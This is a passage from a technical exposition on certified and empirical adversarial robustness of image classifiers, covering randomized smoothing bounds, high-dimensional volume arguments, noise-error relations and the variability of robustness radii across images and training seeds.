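The bound comes from how far the winning label's probability can fall when the input moves. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all regions that contain a share p_A of the cloud, a half-space whose boundary is at right angles to the movement loses the most. Its share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since no other region loses more, the bound holds for every network.

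For a linear classifier the region is a half-space, and the bound is exact. In the example with 3,072 equal weights and a total of 55.4, noise with σ = 0.5 gives the total a standard deviation of 27.7. The winning label then has probability Φ(2), or 0.977, and the bound is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which is the true l_2 radius.

The number of samples limits the radii that the method can certify. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. A million copies would raise this limit to only 4.35σ. The largest radii researchers report may therefore depend on how many samples they drew.

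The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so owners benefit from it only if they deploy that classifier, which requires running the network many times for every input.

Smoothing is much weaker for l_∞, because an l_2 radius of r converts to an l_∞ radius of only r/√n for an image with n coordinates. An l_2 radius of 0.5 becomes 0.009, or 2.3/255, for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and 0.33/255 for a photograph with 150,528 coordinates. Pixel values in a stored photograph change in steps of 1/255, so the l_∞ guarantee covers no change to the photograph, although the l_2 certificate still covers some.

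For any p above 2, the guaranteed l_p radius is

r / n^(1/2 − 1/p).

The l_1 norm avoids this loss, because a change is never shorter in l_1 than in l_2.

Adding more noise does not solve the problem. Certifying 8/255 in l_∞ for such a photograph through this conversion would require an l_2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that radius would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Noise that strong would leave the network almost nothing to recognise.

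Using a different kind of noise doesn't help much either. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad class of noise distributions, the certifiable radius shrinks at the same rate when p is above 2. This limits the radius that can be proved from the vote's probabilities, but the true radius may be larger. For the linear classifier with one weight of 1 and a total of 0.1, for example, the l_2 and l_∞ radii are both 0.1, but converting the l_2 radius to an l_∞ radius gives only 0.0018.

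### How much of a reported radius comes from the tool

Changing the method can alter a published radius as much as changing the network. Weng and colleagues applied several methods to two larger MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. The distances are again l_∞ averages for randomly chosen wrong labels.

| Method | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms, certified | 0.0026 | 0.00007 |
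| Fast-Lin, certified | 0.0308 | 0.0222 |
| Linear programming, certified | 0.0339 | 0.0243 |
| Attack, upper bound | 0.1291 | 0.1484 |

The oldest method, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced, finds the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplies these factors together. On the same three-layer network and images, linear programming certifies a distance about 350 times as large. By all three certified bounds, the two-layer network is more robust, but the attack had to make larger changes to fool the three-layer network. The extra layer may have made the network less robust or only made the certified bounds looser.

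Certified accuracy has the same weakness. Two of the six classifiers that α,β-CROWN took so long to check have the same design, except that one is wider. At a distance of 2/255, the tool certified 66.0% of images for the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the true share is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wider network, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider one may still be more robust.

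## How much of the safe region the ball contains in high dimension

Even an exactly computed radius describes only the safe ball, and the safe region around an input usually extends further. Huang and colleagues claim that the ball's share of the safe region shrinks toward zero as the number of coordinates n grows. They call this the "curse of dimensionality" and give it as one reason to measure volume instead of distance.

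### How volume grows with distance

Scaling a shape in n dimensions by a factor c multiplies its volume by cⁿ. For example, doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume by 2³. A ball of radius r therefore fills a fraction (r/R)ⁿ of a ball of radius R with the same centre, whichever l_p norm defines the balls.

| Radius of the larger ball | Share filled by the smaller ball, n = 3 | Share filled by the smaller ball, n = 3,072 |
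|---|---|---|
| 1.01r | 97% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.1r | 75% | 10⁻¹²⁷ |
| 2r | 12.5% | 10⁻⁹²⁵ |

In 3,072 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.023% of its radius, so a small difference in radius makes a large difference in volume. If a verifier proves a lower bound 1% below the true radius, the certified ball fills only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the safe ball's volume, even though most users would be very happy with a bound that close.

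### When the limit holds

Huang and colleagues state their claim as a limit. As n goes to infinity,

(volume of safe region − volume of safe ball) / volume of safe region → 1.

They place no condition on the safe region, but the limit doesn't hold without one. If the safe region is itself a ball around the input, the expression equals 0 in every dimension. If the region is a ball of radius r(1 + 1/n), the expression tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

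In high dimension, a safe region can also extend far beyond the safe ball while adding almost no volume. Suppose the region consists of a ball of radius r, a point at distance 2r from its centre, and all the line segments that join the point to the ball. This region is shaped like a teardrop, and its tip is twice as far from the centre as the robustness radius. In three dimensions, the tip adds 12.5% to the ball's volume. In 3,072 dimensions, it adds less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of the ball's volume, so the ball fills almost all of the region.

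A general rule covers regions that every straight line from the input leaves only once. For these,

volume of region / volume of safe ball = average of (distance to the boundary / r)ⁿ,

where the average runs over all directions, weighted evenly for a round ball. The limit holds if this average grows without bound as n increases. One long tip is not enough, because the share of directions that point into it shrinks faster than the powers grow.

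Either of two conditions ensures that the safe ball fills a vanishing fraction of the region as the dimension n grows. If the region contains a copy of the safe ball enlarged by a fixed factor c greater than 1, the safe ball fills at most c⁻ⁿ of the region. If the region contains half of such an enlarged ball, the safe ball fills at most 2c⁻ⁿ. A region with a single flat boundary meets the second condition, because at least half of every larger ball around the input lies on the input's side of the boundary. Huang and colleagues' conclusion is therefore probably right for networks whose boundaries are nearly flat, but it depends on the shape of those boundaries as well as the dimension.

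Even where the limit holds, the total volume of the safe region is an odd thing to compare the ball with. All images with values between 0 and 1 form a cube of volume 1, and an l_2 ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶. Nearly all of the cube consists of coloured static, which has no correct label, so a comparison with the whole safe region could be mostly about images that no camera will produce. It is more informative to choose a larger ball of a stated size and measure how much of it the classifier gets wrong.

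### One flat boundary, worked in full

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at an l_2 distance r from the input, and the true label does not change nearby. Suppose also that we add noise drawn uniformly from an l_2 ball of radius R, where R is larger than r. The predicted label changes only if the noise moves the input by more than r in the direction straight toward the boundary.

Almost every noise vector has a length close to R. Its squared length, about R², divides evenly on average among n perpendicular directions, so the movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of about R/√n. In high dimension this movement is also close to normally distributed. The boundary is r√n/R standard deviations away, which gives

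misclassified share ≈ Φ(−r√n / R),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The next table applies this to n = 3,072. Its first two error shares come from the exact formula for a ball, since the normal approximation is poor so far from the mean.

| Radius of the larger ball | Share filled by the safe ball | Misclassified share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1r | 10⁻¹²⁷ | 10⁻¹¹⁷¹ |
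| 2r | 10⁻⁹²⁵ | 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |
| 10r | 10⁻³⁰⁷² | 10⁻⁸ |
| 18r | 10⁻³⁸⁵⁶ | 0.001 |
| 55r | 10⁻⁵³⁴⁶ | 0.16 |

The second row shows why the critics find the radius misleading. In a ball twice as wide as the safe ball, the safe ball and the errors each occupy almost none of the volume. The rest is correctly labelled space that the radius does not measure.

A tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations. For n = 3,072, the largest ball that meets this tolerance has a radius of r√n/3.09, or about 18r. In three dimensions, the largest such ball has a radius of only 1.04r, so the two measures nearly agree.

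The calculation for l_∞ is similar. Take a linear classifier with n weights of 1, whose label changes once noise lowers its score by nr. Uniform noise between −R and R in each coordinate has a standard deviation of R/√3, so the sum over n coordinates has a standard deviation of R√(n/3). The misclassified share is then Φ(−r√(3n)/R). For n = 3,072, √(3n) is 96, so the share reaches 0.1% when R is 96r/3.09, or about 31r. This accounts for the gap between 4.6 and 143 pixel levels in the earlier linear example.

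### The gap depends on the norm and the weights

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform l_p and Gaussian noise*, give a formula for any linear classifier and any l_p norm. The radius at which evenly drawn noise causes a small, fixed share of errors is the robustness radius multiplied by a number of the order of

n^(1/p) × (l_q norm of w) / (l_2 norm of w),

where w is the list of weights and 1/p + 1/q = 1. In l_2 this factor is always √n. In other norms it depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. The table gives the radius that meets a tolerance of 0.001 for n = 3,072, calculated separately for each case.

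| Linear classifier | l_1 noise | l_2 noise | l_∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all coordinates | 13r | 18r | 31r |
| Weight on one coordinate only | 495r | 18r | 1.002r |

Here r is the radius in the norm that heads each column. A classifier that uses a single coordinate gains no tolerance of random l_∞ noise beyond r, because the other 3,071 coordinates cannot cancel a harmful change to that one. In l_1, the same classifier tolerates random noise much larger than r, because noise drawn uniformly from an l_1 ball gives each coordinate only a tiny part of the total. No fixed multiplier can therefore convert a robustness radius into a tolerance of random noise.

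Franceschi and colleagues extend the formula for linear classifiers to networks whose boundary is approximately flat near the closest error, and test it on VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, with 200 ImageNet photographs. They estimate the distance to the closest error with DeepFool, predict how much uniformly drawn noise would make the network err 1.5% of the time, and check the prediction by sampling. The prediction was accurate for all the norms they tested, even though they had set the formula's one free constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

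They also apply the result to a disturbance that occurs in practice, the rounding errors from storing an image with fewer levels of brightness. These errors resemble uniform noise in an l_∞ ball. They use the robustness radius to predict how many levels each photograph needs, and the predictions roughly match their tests on 8,000 photographs. Most photographs kept their label with only 3 bits, or eight levels. A user who looked only at the robustness radius would have expected such coarse rounding to be dangerous.

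Noise that favours particular directions can remove the advantage. For Gaussian noise of a fixed average squared length, the factor is √n if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but only 1 if it all lies along w, as a change in brightness does for the classifier with equal weights. In a less extreme test, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs. The size of noise that caused errors 15% of the time was mostly between half and twice √n times the distance to the nearest error, as they had predicted, but it sometimes exceeded the upper limit for images with many white pixels.

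### Why random noise has to be so much longer

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explain the factor √n by treating random and worst-case changes as two ends of a scale. They pick m random directions and find the smallest l_2 change that alters the label using only those directions. If m equals n, the change can point in any direction, and its size is the robustness radius. If m is 1, the change must lie along a single random line.

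A random line in high dimension is almost at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary. Moving a distance L along it typically brings the input only about L/√n closer, so covering the distance r takes a movement of about r√n. With m directions to combine, the searcher can find one that makes progress at a rate of about √(m/n). The smallest successful change then has a length of about

r × √(n/m).

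For linear classifiers, this holds with high probability, up to constants that approach 1 as m grows but are much looser for a single random line. The maximum noise at a tolerance of 0.001 is also smaller than r√n, because at most one in a thousand changes of that size may reach the boundary. Dividing √3,072 by 3.09 reduces the factor from 55 to 18.

Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. Roughly, a ball of radius 5n/m times r must be able to touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. For a single random line (m = 1) in 3,072 dimensions, that radius is about 15,000r. They could not measure a real network's curvature in so many dimensions, so they relied on two-dimensional pictures of the boundary, which looked nearly straight except where the regions of three labels met.

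Their measurements give better support. For four networks, on 1,000 random samples each, they divided the smallest change found within a random m-dimensional subspace by the smallest found in the full n-dimensional input space, and compared this ratio with √(n/m). When m was a quarter of n, the average ratio was within 1% of the prediction. When m was a hundredth of n, it was 4% too high for VGG-19 and 10% too high for a small CIFAR-10 network. All the distances come from an approximate search, so each ratio compares two upper bounds. The reported averages also stop at a hundredth of n, so support for the case of a single random line has to come from the theorem and from tests such as those on VGG-19 with even noise.

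### Error under Gaussian noise and distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, run the argument in the opposite direction, from the error rate to the distance. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. With a flat boundary, the classifier mislabels a share μ = Φ(−r/σ) of the noisy copies. Solving for the distance gives

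r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 away. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. On this account, a flat boundary and an ordinary error rate in noise are enough for small adversarial changes to cause errors, even if the boundary has no pockets or folds.

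Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√n. Substituting that length for R in the flat-boundary formula turns r√n/R into r/σ, which does not depend on n. If a camera's sensor adds the same amount of noise to each pixel, a higher resolution therefore brings no extra safety unless r grows as well. For a fixed r, the ratio of the noise's total length to the length of the shortest harmful change grows as √n, but only because adding pixels makes the noise longer.

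To test the relation on real networks, Ford and colleagues found, for each test image, the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, it would lie 2.33σ from the image. They compared this distance with that of the nearest error found by projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient. Most points for their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks lay close to the prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the comparison provides little information about images whose errors are more distant.

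Such a prediction, when based on the rate of one wrong label, can miss much closer errors with other labels, as one ImageNet picture shows. At σ = 0.08, the network mislabelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle", which puts the nearest poodle error at 0.246 if the boundary is flat. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

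For one CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues report an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 and a predicted distance to the nearest error of 0.081. Their formula gives a distance of 0.115 for that rate, and 0.081 for a rate of about 2.1%, so one of the two reported figures is probably a misprint. The attack found an error at a distance of 0.159, farther than either prediction.

### How far the flat picture can be trusted

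The error rate determines the radius only if the shape of the boundary is known. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, only 1% of noisy copies lie more than about 5.7 from the original. A classifier that errs at exactly the points beyond that distance has the same 1% error rate as the linear classifier above, but its radius is 5.7 instead of 0.23. Another classifier might have a region of errors very close to the original that is too small to noticeably affect the error rate, and its radius would be nearly zero.

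A real network provides a milder example. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made an MNIST network more robust to small changes but no more accurate in noise. They attribute this to a decision boundary that is not close to flat. For such a network, the error rate in noise is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary.

Results on larger noise are also hard to reconcile with a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat, raising the tolerance from 1% to 20% would multiply the allowed radius by 2.33/0.84, or about 2.8. In Huang and colleagues' measurements on ResNet18, the average radius rose by a factor of only 1.24. Nine independent flat boundaries at equal distances, one for each wrong label, would give a factor of about 1.5. At those distances errors seem to lie in many directions, so extrapolating from the nearest error would overstate how much noise the network can take.

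The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that if any classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary attains this limit exactly. In the example, half of all noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error even if the original is 5.7 away from one. Ford and colleagues report that five real networks came close to the limit, which suggests that adversarial training mainly increases the distance from noisy images to errors by lowering the error rate in noise. Related theorems apply to ordinary inputs but need assumptions about the data.

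Because noise and distance are linked, testers can also check published defences with little computation. Several ImageNet defences appeared to increase the distance to the nearest error only because they left attackers without useful gradients. Ford and colleagues found that these defences did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise either, so testing a few thousand noisy copies could have cast doubt on them without any attack. Failing this test does not prove that a defence leaves the radius unchanged, since the MNIST network's radius had increased although its accuracy in noise had not.

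### A bound without the flatness assumption

Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proves a bound for random changes that does not require the decision boundary to be flat. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network behaves linearly as long as no unit switches on or off.

1. The points at which units switch, together with the decision boundary, divide the input space into cells with flat faces. Within a cell the label is constant.
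2. A cell can be one of an enormous number, but it has at most k faces, where k is the number of units in the network.
3. Let a be the l_2 distance from the input to the nearest face. A random change of length R crosses any given face with probability at most exp(−a²n / (2R²)).
4. A change that alters the label must leave the cell, and so must cross at least one of its faces. Adding up the faces gives

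   probability of a changed label ≤ k × exp(−a²n / (2R²)).

For n = 3,072 and a limit of 0.001, a network with one unit can withstand random changes of length up to 15a, and one with 10,000 units can withstand changes of up to 9.8a. This length depends on k only through its logarithm, so it falls slowly as units are added, and it does not depend on how the units are arranged in layers. Kůrková concludes that ReLU networks are well suited to high-dimensional data.

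The bound is weak when a is small, and a may be far smaller than the distance to the nearest error because it is the distance to the nearest point where any unit switches. In the two-unit classifier used earlier to illustrate verification, the input (0, 0) has an l_∞ robustness radius of 0.5, but both units switch at that input. So a is zero, and the upper bound on the probability of a changed label is 2, which is uninformative. In a network with thousands of units, some unit is likely to switch very near almost any input. If a is less than a tenth of the l_2 robustness radius, the limit of 9.8a lies inside the safe ball, where the probability of a changed label is already zero.

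Kůrková gives no measurements of a for trained networks, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The bound shrinks exponentially with n only if a and R stay fixed as n grows. If the amount of noise per pixel is fixed instead, R grows as √n and the exponent no longer depends on n, as in the Gaussian case. By the formula, inputs within a distance of order 1/√n from a face should not benefit from high dimension, though Kůrková gives this distance as order 1/n.

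According to Kůrková, the proof does not extend to convolutional networks. This may be too cautious, because a convolutional layer is also a set of weighted sums, with many weights equal to zero and others shared. If its units are ReLUs, the count of faces should still apply, though max-pooling layers would add faces.

The paper relates its results to a conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie arbitrarily close to virtually every test image, as fractions lie close to every number. The bound supports the claim that they are improbable for inputs far enough from any face. The claim that they lie arbitrarily close is false for ReLU networks, because every input inside a cell has a ball around it with a constant label. Huang and colleagues had already ruled out that claim for continuous networks wherever one label scores strictly highest,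 by proving that the radius is positive.

### Estimating the volume near the boundary

Sampling can estimate a share of a region equally well in any dimension, but it usually can't make the total volume of an irregular region similarly easy to estimate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which compares adversarial examples at several image resolutions, reduces the resolution for one part of its analysis solely to make a volume estimate feasible.

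Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the volume of space within a small distance t of the decision boundary. Hermann Weyl published a formula in 1939 that gives this volume as about 2t times the boundary's surface area when the boundary is smooth and t is small. A crumpled boundary therefore has more space near it than a flatter one.

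They take 100,000 random points in a chosen region, run a fast one-step attack from each, and count the points where the attack changes the label within distance t, which means the robustness radius there is at most t. The method therefore uses volume to measure how common small radii are, whereas Huang and colleagues use it to measure how common errors are. The count tends to be too low because the attack misses some nearby errors.

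Burfitt and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings of dropout, which randomly disables units during training. They made one estimate by sampling l_∞ balls around training images, usually with a radius of 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. They made another by sampling balls around points where the label changes on a straight line between two training images of different classes.

In convolutional networks, the volume near the boundary around training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout setting with the best test accuracy. Around the points between classes, the volume generally rose with dropout, though only slightly on two of the three data sets. In fully connected networks, the pattern varied with the data and the training method. The same network can therefore look better or worse depending on where the tester samples, and a smaller volume near the boundary does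 not always mean higher accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues compared the volumes with test accuracy but not with the robustness radii of the original images, so their results do not show which of the two measures better predicts failures.

### What the volumes mean for noise and for attacks

Critics of the robustness radius have the better case when the noise is random. A classifier with a nearly flat boundary can tolerate uniformly drawn l_2 noise whose norm is many times its robustness radius, and tests on real networks support this. Someone who rejects a network because the expected noise exceeds its radius may therefore reject one that would almost never fail.

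Defenders of the radius reply that none of this helps against an attacker. With a flat boundary, errors fill 10⁻¹⁹⁴ of a ball of radius 2r, yet an attacker who follows the gradient reaches them in one step. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem strengthens this reply by showing that the attacker does not need full control. If an attacker can use only a random hundredth of the directions, about 31 of the 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest harmful change is only ten times the radius. In complex images, a change of that size may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues built a change entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

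The defenders also reply that testers sample almost only the largest changes to the input. Huang and colleagues compare the safe ball to a "hollow ball" because nearly all of its volume lies near its edge, but the same is true of the balls in which they measure the share of misclassified points. Sampling this way does no harm when the boundary is flat, because smaller changes are then safer, but it can miss a thin ring of errors closer to the input, as in the earlier example.

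A tester can avoid the problem by drawing the length of the noise uniformly between 0 and R, then choosing a direction. The chance of landing in the safe ball is then at least r/R in any dimension. For R = 1.1r that is 91%, compared with 10⁻¹²⁷ for noise spread evenly by volume. Real disturbances need not follow either distribution. The vanishing share that Huang and colleagues describe comes from giving every unit of volume the same weight, but a faint shadow and a strong one may be equally common, even though changes as large as the strong one occupy far more of the input space. To predict failures, a tester would have to record how large the disturbances are in use and in which directions they move the input.

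## How the radius depends on where the test point lies

Huang and colleagues also object that the radius depends on where in the safe region the test point lies. Two images in the same region can have very different radii even if random noise almost never changes the label of either. Defenders of the radius reply that testers should want to know which inputs lie close to the decision boundary.

### Two points in one slab

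Suppose the safe region is a slab containing every point whose first coordinate lies between −1 and 1. In the l_2 norm, a point whose first coordinate is 0 has a radius of 1, and a point whose first coordinate is 0.9 has a radius of 0.1.

If n = 3,072, noise of length 1 in a random direction changes a point's first coordinate with a standard deviation of only 0.018. This noise is ten times as long as the second point's radius, but it changes the label only if it moves the point more than 0.1 towards the nearer face of the slab, which happens about once in 70 million trials. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for flat boundaries. The bound implies that noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 would also change this point's label less than once in ten million trials.

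The example depends on the slab having flat faces. If the safe region is a ball of radius 1, a point 0.9 from its centre also has a robustness radius of 0.1, but noise of length 1 takes it outside almost every time. The noise is nearly at right angles to the line from the centre to the point, so the point ends up about 1.35 from the centre. The same noise can therefore leave one input inside its safe region and take another outside, even when both have the same robustness radius.

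Huang and colleagues' measure, the ε-weakened radius, also depends on position. In the slab, the longest noise that changes the label at most once in a thousand trials has a length of about 17 at the centre and 1.8 at the point near the face. The measure falls by a factor of 9.4, almost as much as the robustness radius. A tester can avoid this problem by fixing the length of the noise and reporting the share of trials that are misclassified. For noise of length 1, that share is close to zero at both points.

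Results from real networks fall between the slab and the ball. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and for a typical pair a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They also tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. When the changes were up to five times as long as the successful attack, only 2.6% of the images had at least one failure. At ten times the length, 41% did. A flat boundary at the attack's distance would have produced almost no failures in either test, so either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack missed closer errors. A flat boundary at 63% of the attack's distance would be enough to explain the 41%.

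### What one radius implies about nearby points

The radius cannot change by more than the distance the point moves. For any two inputs x and y, with radii and distance in the same norm,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ distance from x to y.

Let d be the distance between two test points x and y. If y lies inside the safe ball of x, the ball of radius r(x) − d around y also fits inside it, so r(y) ≥ r(x) − d. If y lies outside, r(x) − d is zero or negative, so the inequality still holds. The same argument with x and y exchanged gives r(x) ≥ r(y) − d, so the two radii differ by at most d.

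In the slab, moving the point by 0.9 lowers its radius from 1 to 0.1, which is the fastest fall the inequality allows. If an image has a radius of 1, every image within 0.3 of it has a radius of at least 0.7. The radius therefore describes a test image and its near neighbours, not the whole safe region. Two different photographs usually differ by far more than the radius of either, so the radius at one gives no useful bound on the radius at the other.

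### Three causes of a small radius

An input can lie near the decision boundary for different reasons, which call for different responses. Suppose a classifier separates two species of fish by one measurement, and the true border between the species is at 2.

- **The input is close to the true border.** A fish that measures 1.95 has a radius of 0.05 if the classifier's boundary is at 2. This small radius is correct, because any classifier with a larger one would mislabel some fish of the other species.
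- **The input is in a sparse part of the data.** If every fish in the training data measures either 0 to 1 or 3 to 4, a boundary anywhere between 1 and 3 fits the data perfectly. The radius of a rare fish that measures 1.7 then depends largely on luck, and the classifier may even mislabel it.
- **The learned boundary is in the wrong place.** If the boundary is at 1.1, a common fish that measures 1.0 has a radius of 0.1, although moving the boundary to 2 would raise its radius to 1.

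Only the last two are faults in the classifier or its data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures the gaps between classes in image data to find out how often the first applies. A data set is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, a classifier can label every example correctly and have a radius of at least r at each one by assigning each input to the class with the nearest example. An example from class A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so A remains the closest.

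The paper finds that four image data sets are r-separated, with r much larger than the changes attackers typically use in experiments. So when a network fails on one of these images after such a small change, the cause is not that the image is too close to another class in the data. However, the measured gap is the smallest among the images collected, and adding more images can only shrink it. The classifier in the proof also needs to know every possible member of each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise to new data, and emphasises the amount of training data.

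Realistic images fill only a thin, curved surface in the input space, often called the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this surface. They also found adversarial examples that stay on it, and concluded that these are generalisation errors, like a network's mistakes on new test images. A small radius may therefore come from an error in a direction in which real images never vary. Such an error matters if someone attacks the system or the sensor adds noise, but not if the classifier receives only ordinary images.

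Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* that adversarial training protects test images less well the further they lie from the training images. They called regions where training data is sparse blind spots, and reached them on MNIST just by rescaling and shifting the pixel values. The network still labelled the altered digits correctly, but attacks on them succeeded much more easily. Networks trained for certification also had blind spots.

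Part of this effect may come from the scale of the pixel values. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every pixel value by 0.7 also multiplies every score by 0.7. The label stays the same, but the distance to the decision boundary, which is the radius, shrinks by 30%. A tester who compares the radii of bright and dim images may therefore be measuring little more than brightness.

### How much radii vary between images

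Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured how widely radii vary. They tested 12 MNIST networks that researchers often use to test verification tools, on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each image that a network labelled correctly, they used a verification tool to search for the l_∞ radius in steps of 0.002. On the training images, a search took about 12 checks and nearly two hours. In 2.6% of the searches, a check near the answer failed to finish, so the reported radius may be too low.

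The radii varied enough to change the ranking of networks. The table compares two of them on the training images.

| Network | Images with a radius above 0.012 | Images with a radius above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

Researchers often use 0.012 as the test distance. At that distance, the network named net looks better than relu_4_1024, which had the highest median radius of all 12 networks but small radii for several images.

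For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that a user could therefore estimate a network's robustness without verifying many images. That may be optimistic, because 100 images are too few to test the lower tail of the distribution, where the most fragile inputs are. For most of the adversarially trained networks they examined, the radii did not fit a log-normal distribution.

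If small radii came mainly from ambiguous images, the same images should have small radii in every network. The average rank correlation between two networks' radii was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means that both networks put the images in the same order. On test images, one network's ranking therefore accounts for only about 15% of the variation in another's. Some images seem to be harder for all the networks, but most of the variation on test images is specific to the network.

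Ordinary MNIST digits in the test set did not have noticeably smaller radii than those in the training set, so being absent from the training data did not by itself put an image noticeably closer to the decision boundary. This does not contradict the work on blind spots, which concerned unusual images and adversarially trained networks.

### How much radii vary between training runs

Changing the random seed used in training, which sets details such as a network's initial weights, can also move the boundary. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* tests this with ten small residual networks that differ only in their seeds. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tried to certify the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per query.

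| l_∞ distance | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 points. All ten networks were given the same images with the same true labels, so ambiguous images cannot explain the differences between the networks.

The radii probably vary much less than these figures suggest. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the certified share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 of distance, so a network whose radii were all 0.001 larger than another's would score about 30 points higher at 0.007. The standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference in radius of only about 14%. For the paper's second data set, photographs of Mars that may show frost, the standard deviation at a distance of 0.0009 was 11.8 points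 and the share was falling by about 9 points per 0.0001, which also suggests a difference of about 14%. Reporting the median radius for each seed would show this variation directly.

The paper also tests whether a seed that gives a more robust network on some images does so on others. It splits the 100 images into halves and compares the ten networks' scores on each. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so some networks were consistently more robust than others. On the Mars photographs, it was as low as 0.311. Chance may explain part of the low correlation, because a typical difference of six percentage points between networks is three of the 50 images in each half.

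### Screening inputs by their radius

If the radius depends on the input, it may help identify inputs that the network is likely to misclassify. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed radii for images in 34 small networks and found that, in every network, correctly classified images had a larger average radius than misclassified ones. In a convolutional network with 98.62% accuracy on MNIST, the average was 0.0175 for correctly classified images and 0.0064 for misclassified ones.

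These are certified lower bounds from a fast, incomplete method. Liu and colleagues compared them with nearly exact radii on one small network. Some bounds were zero, and the rest were between 44% and 100% of the true value. The bounds were good enough to separate the groups, and each check took less than a second, while a complete check took 11 seconds.

Liu and colleagues propose rejecting any input whose radius is below a threshold. This doesn't require the true label, so a system can do it while running. The table shows their results for 100 images of each kind on the convolutional network. The last two columns combine these results with the network's accuracy.

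| Threshold | Correct images rejected | Misclassified images rejected | All ordinary images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.38% |
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 0.7% | 0.71% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 4.0% | 0.36% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 14% | 0.05% |

At a threshold of 0.010, the network had labelled about three quarters of the rejected images correctly, because correctly labelled images are much more common than mislabelled ones. The threshold may still be useful if a person can examine the rejected images. Liu and colleagues did not compare the radius with simpler warning signs, such as a small gap between the two highest scores, which the network provides without extra computation.

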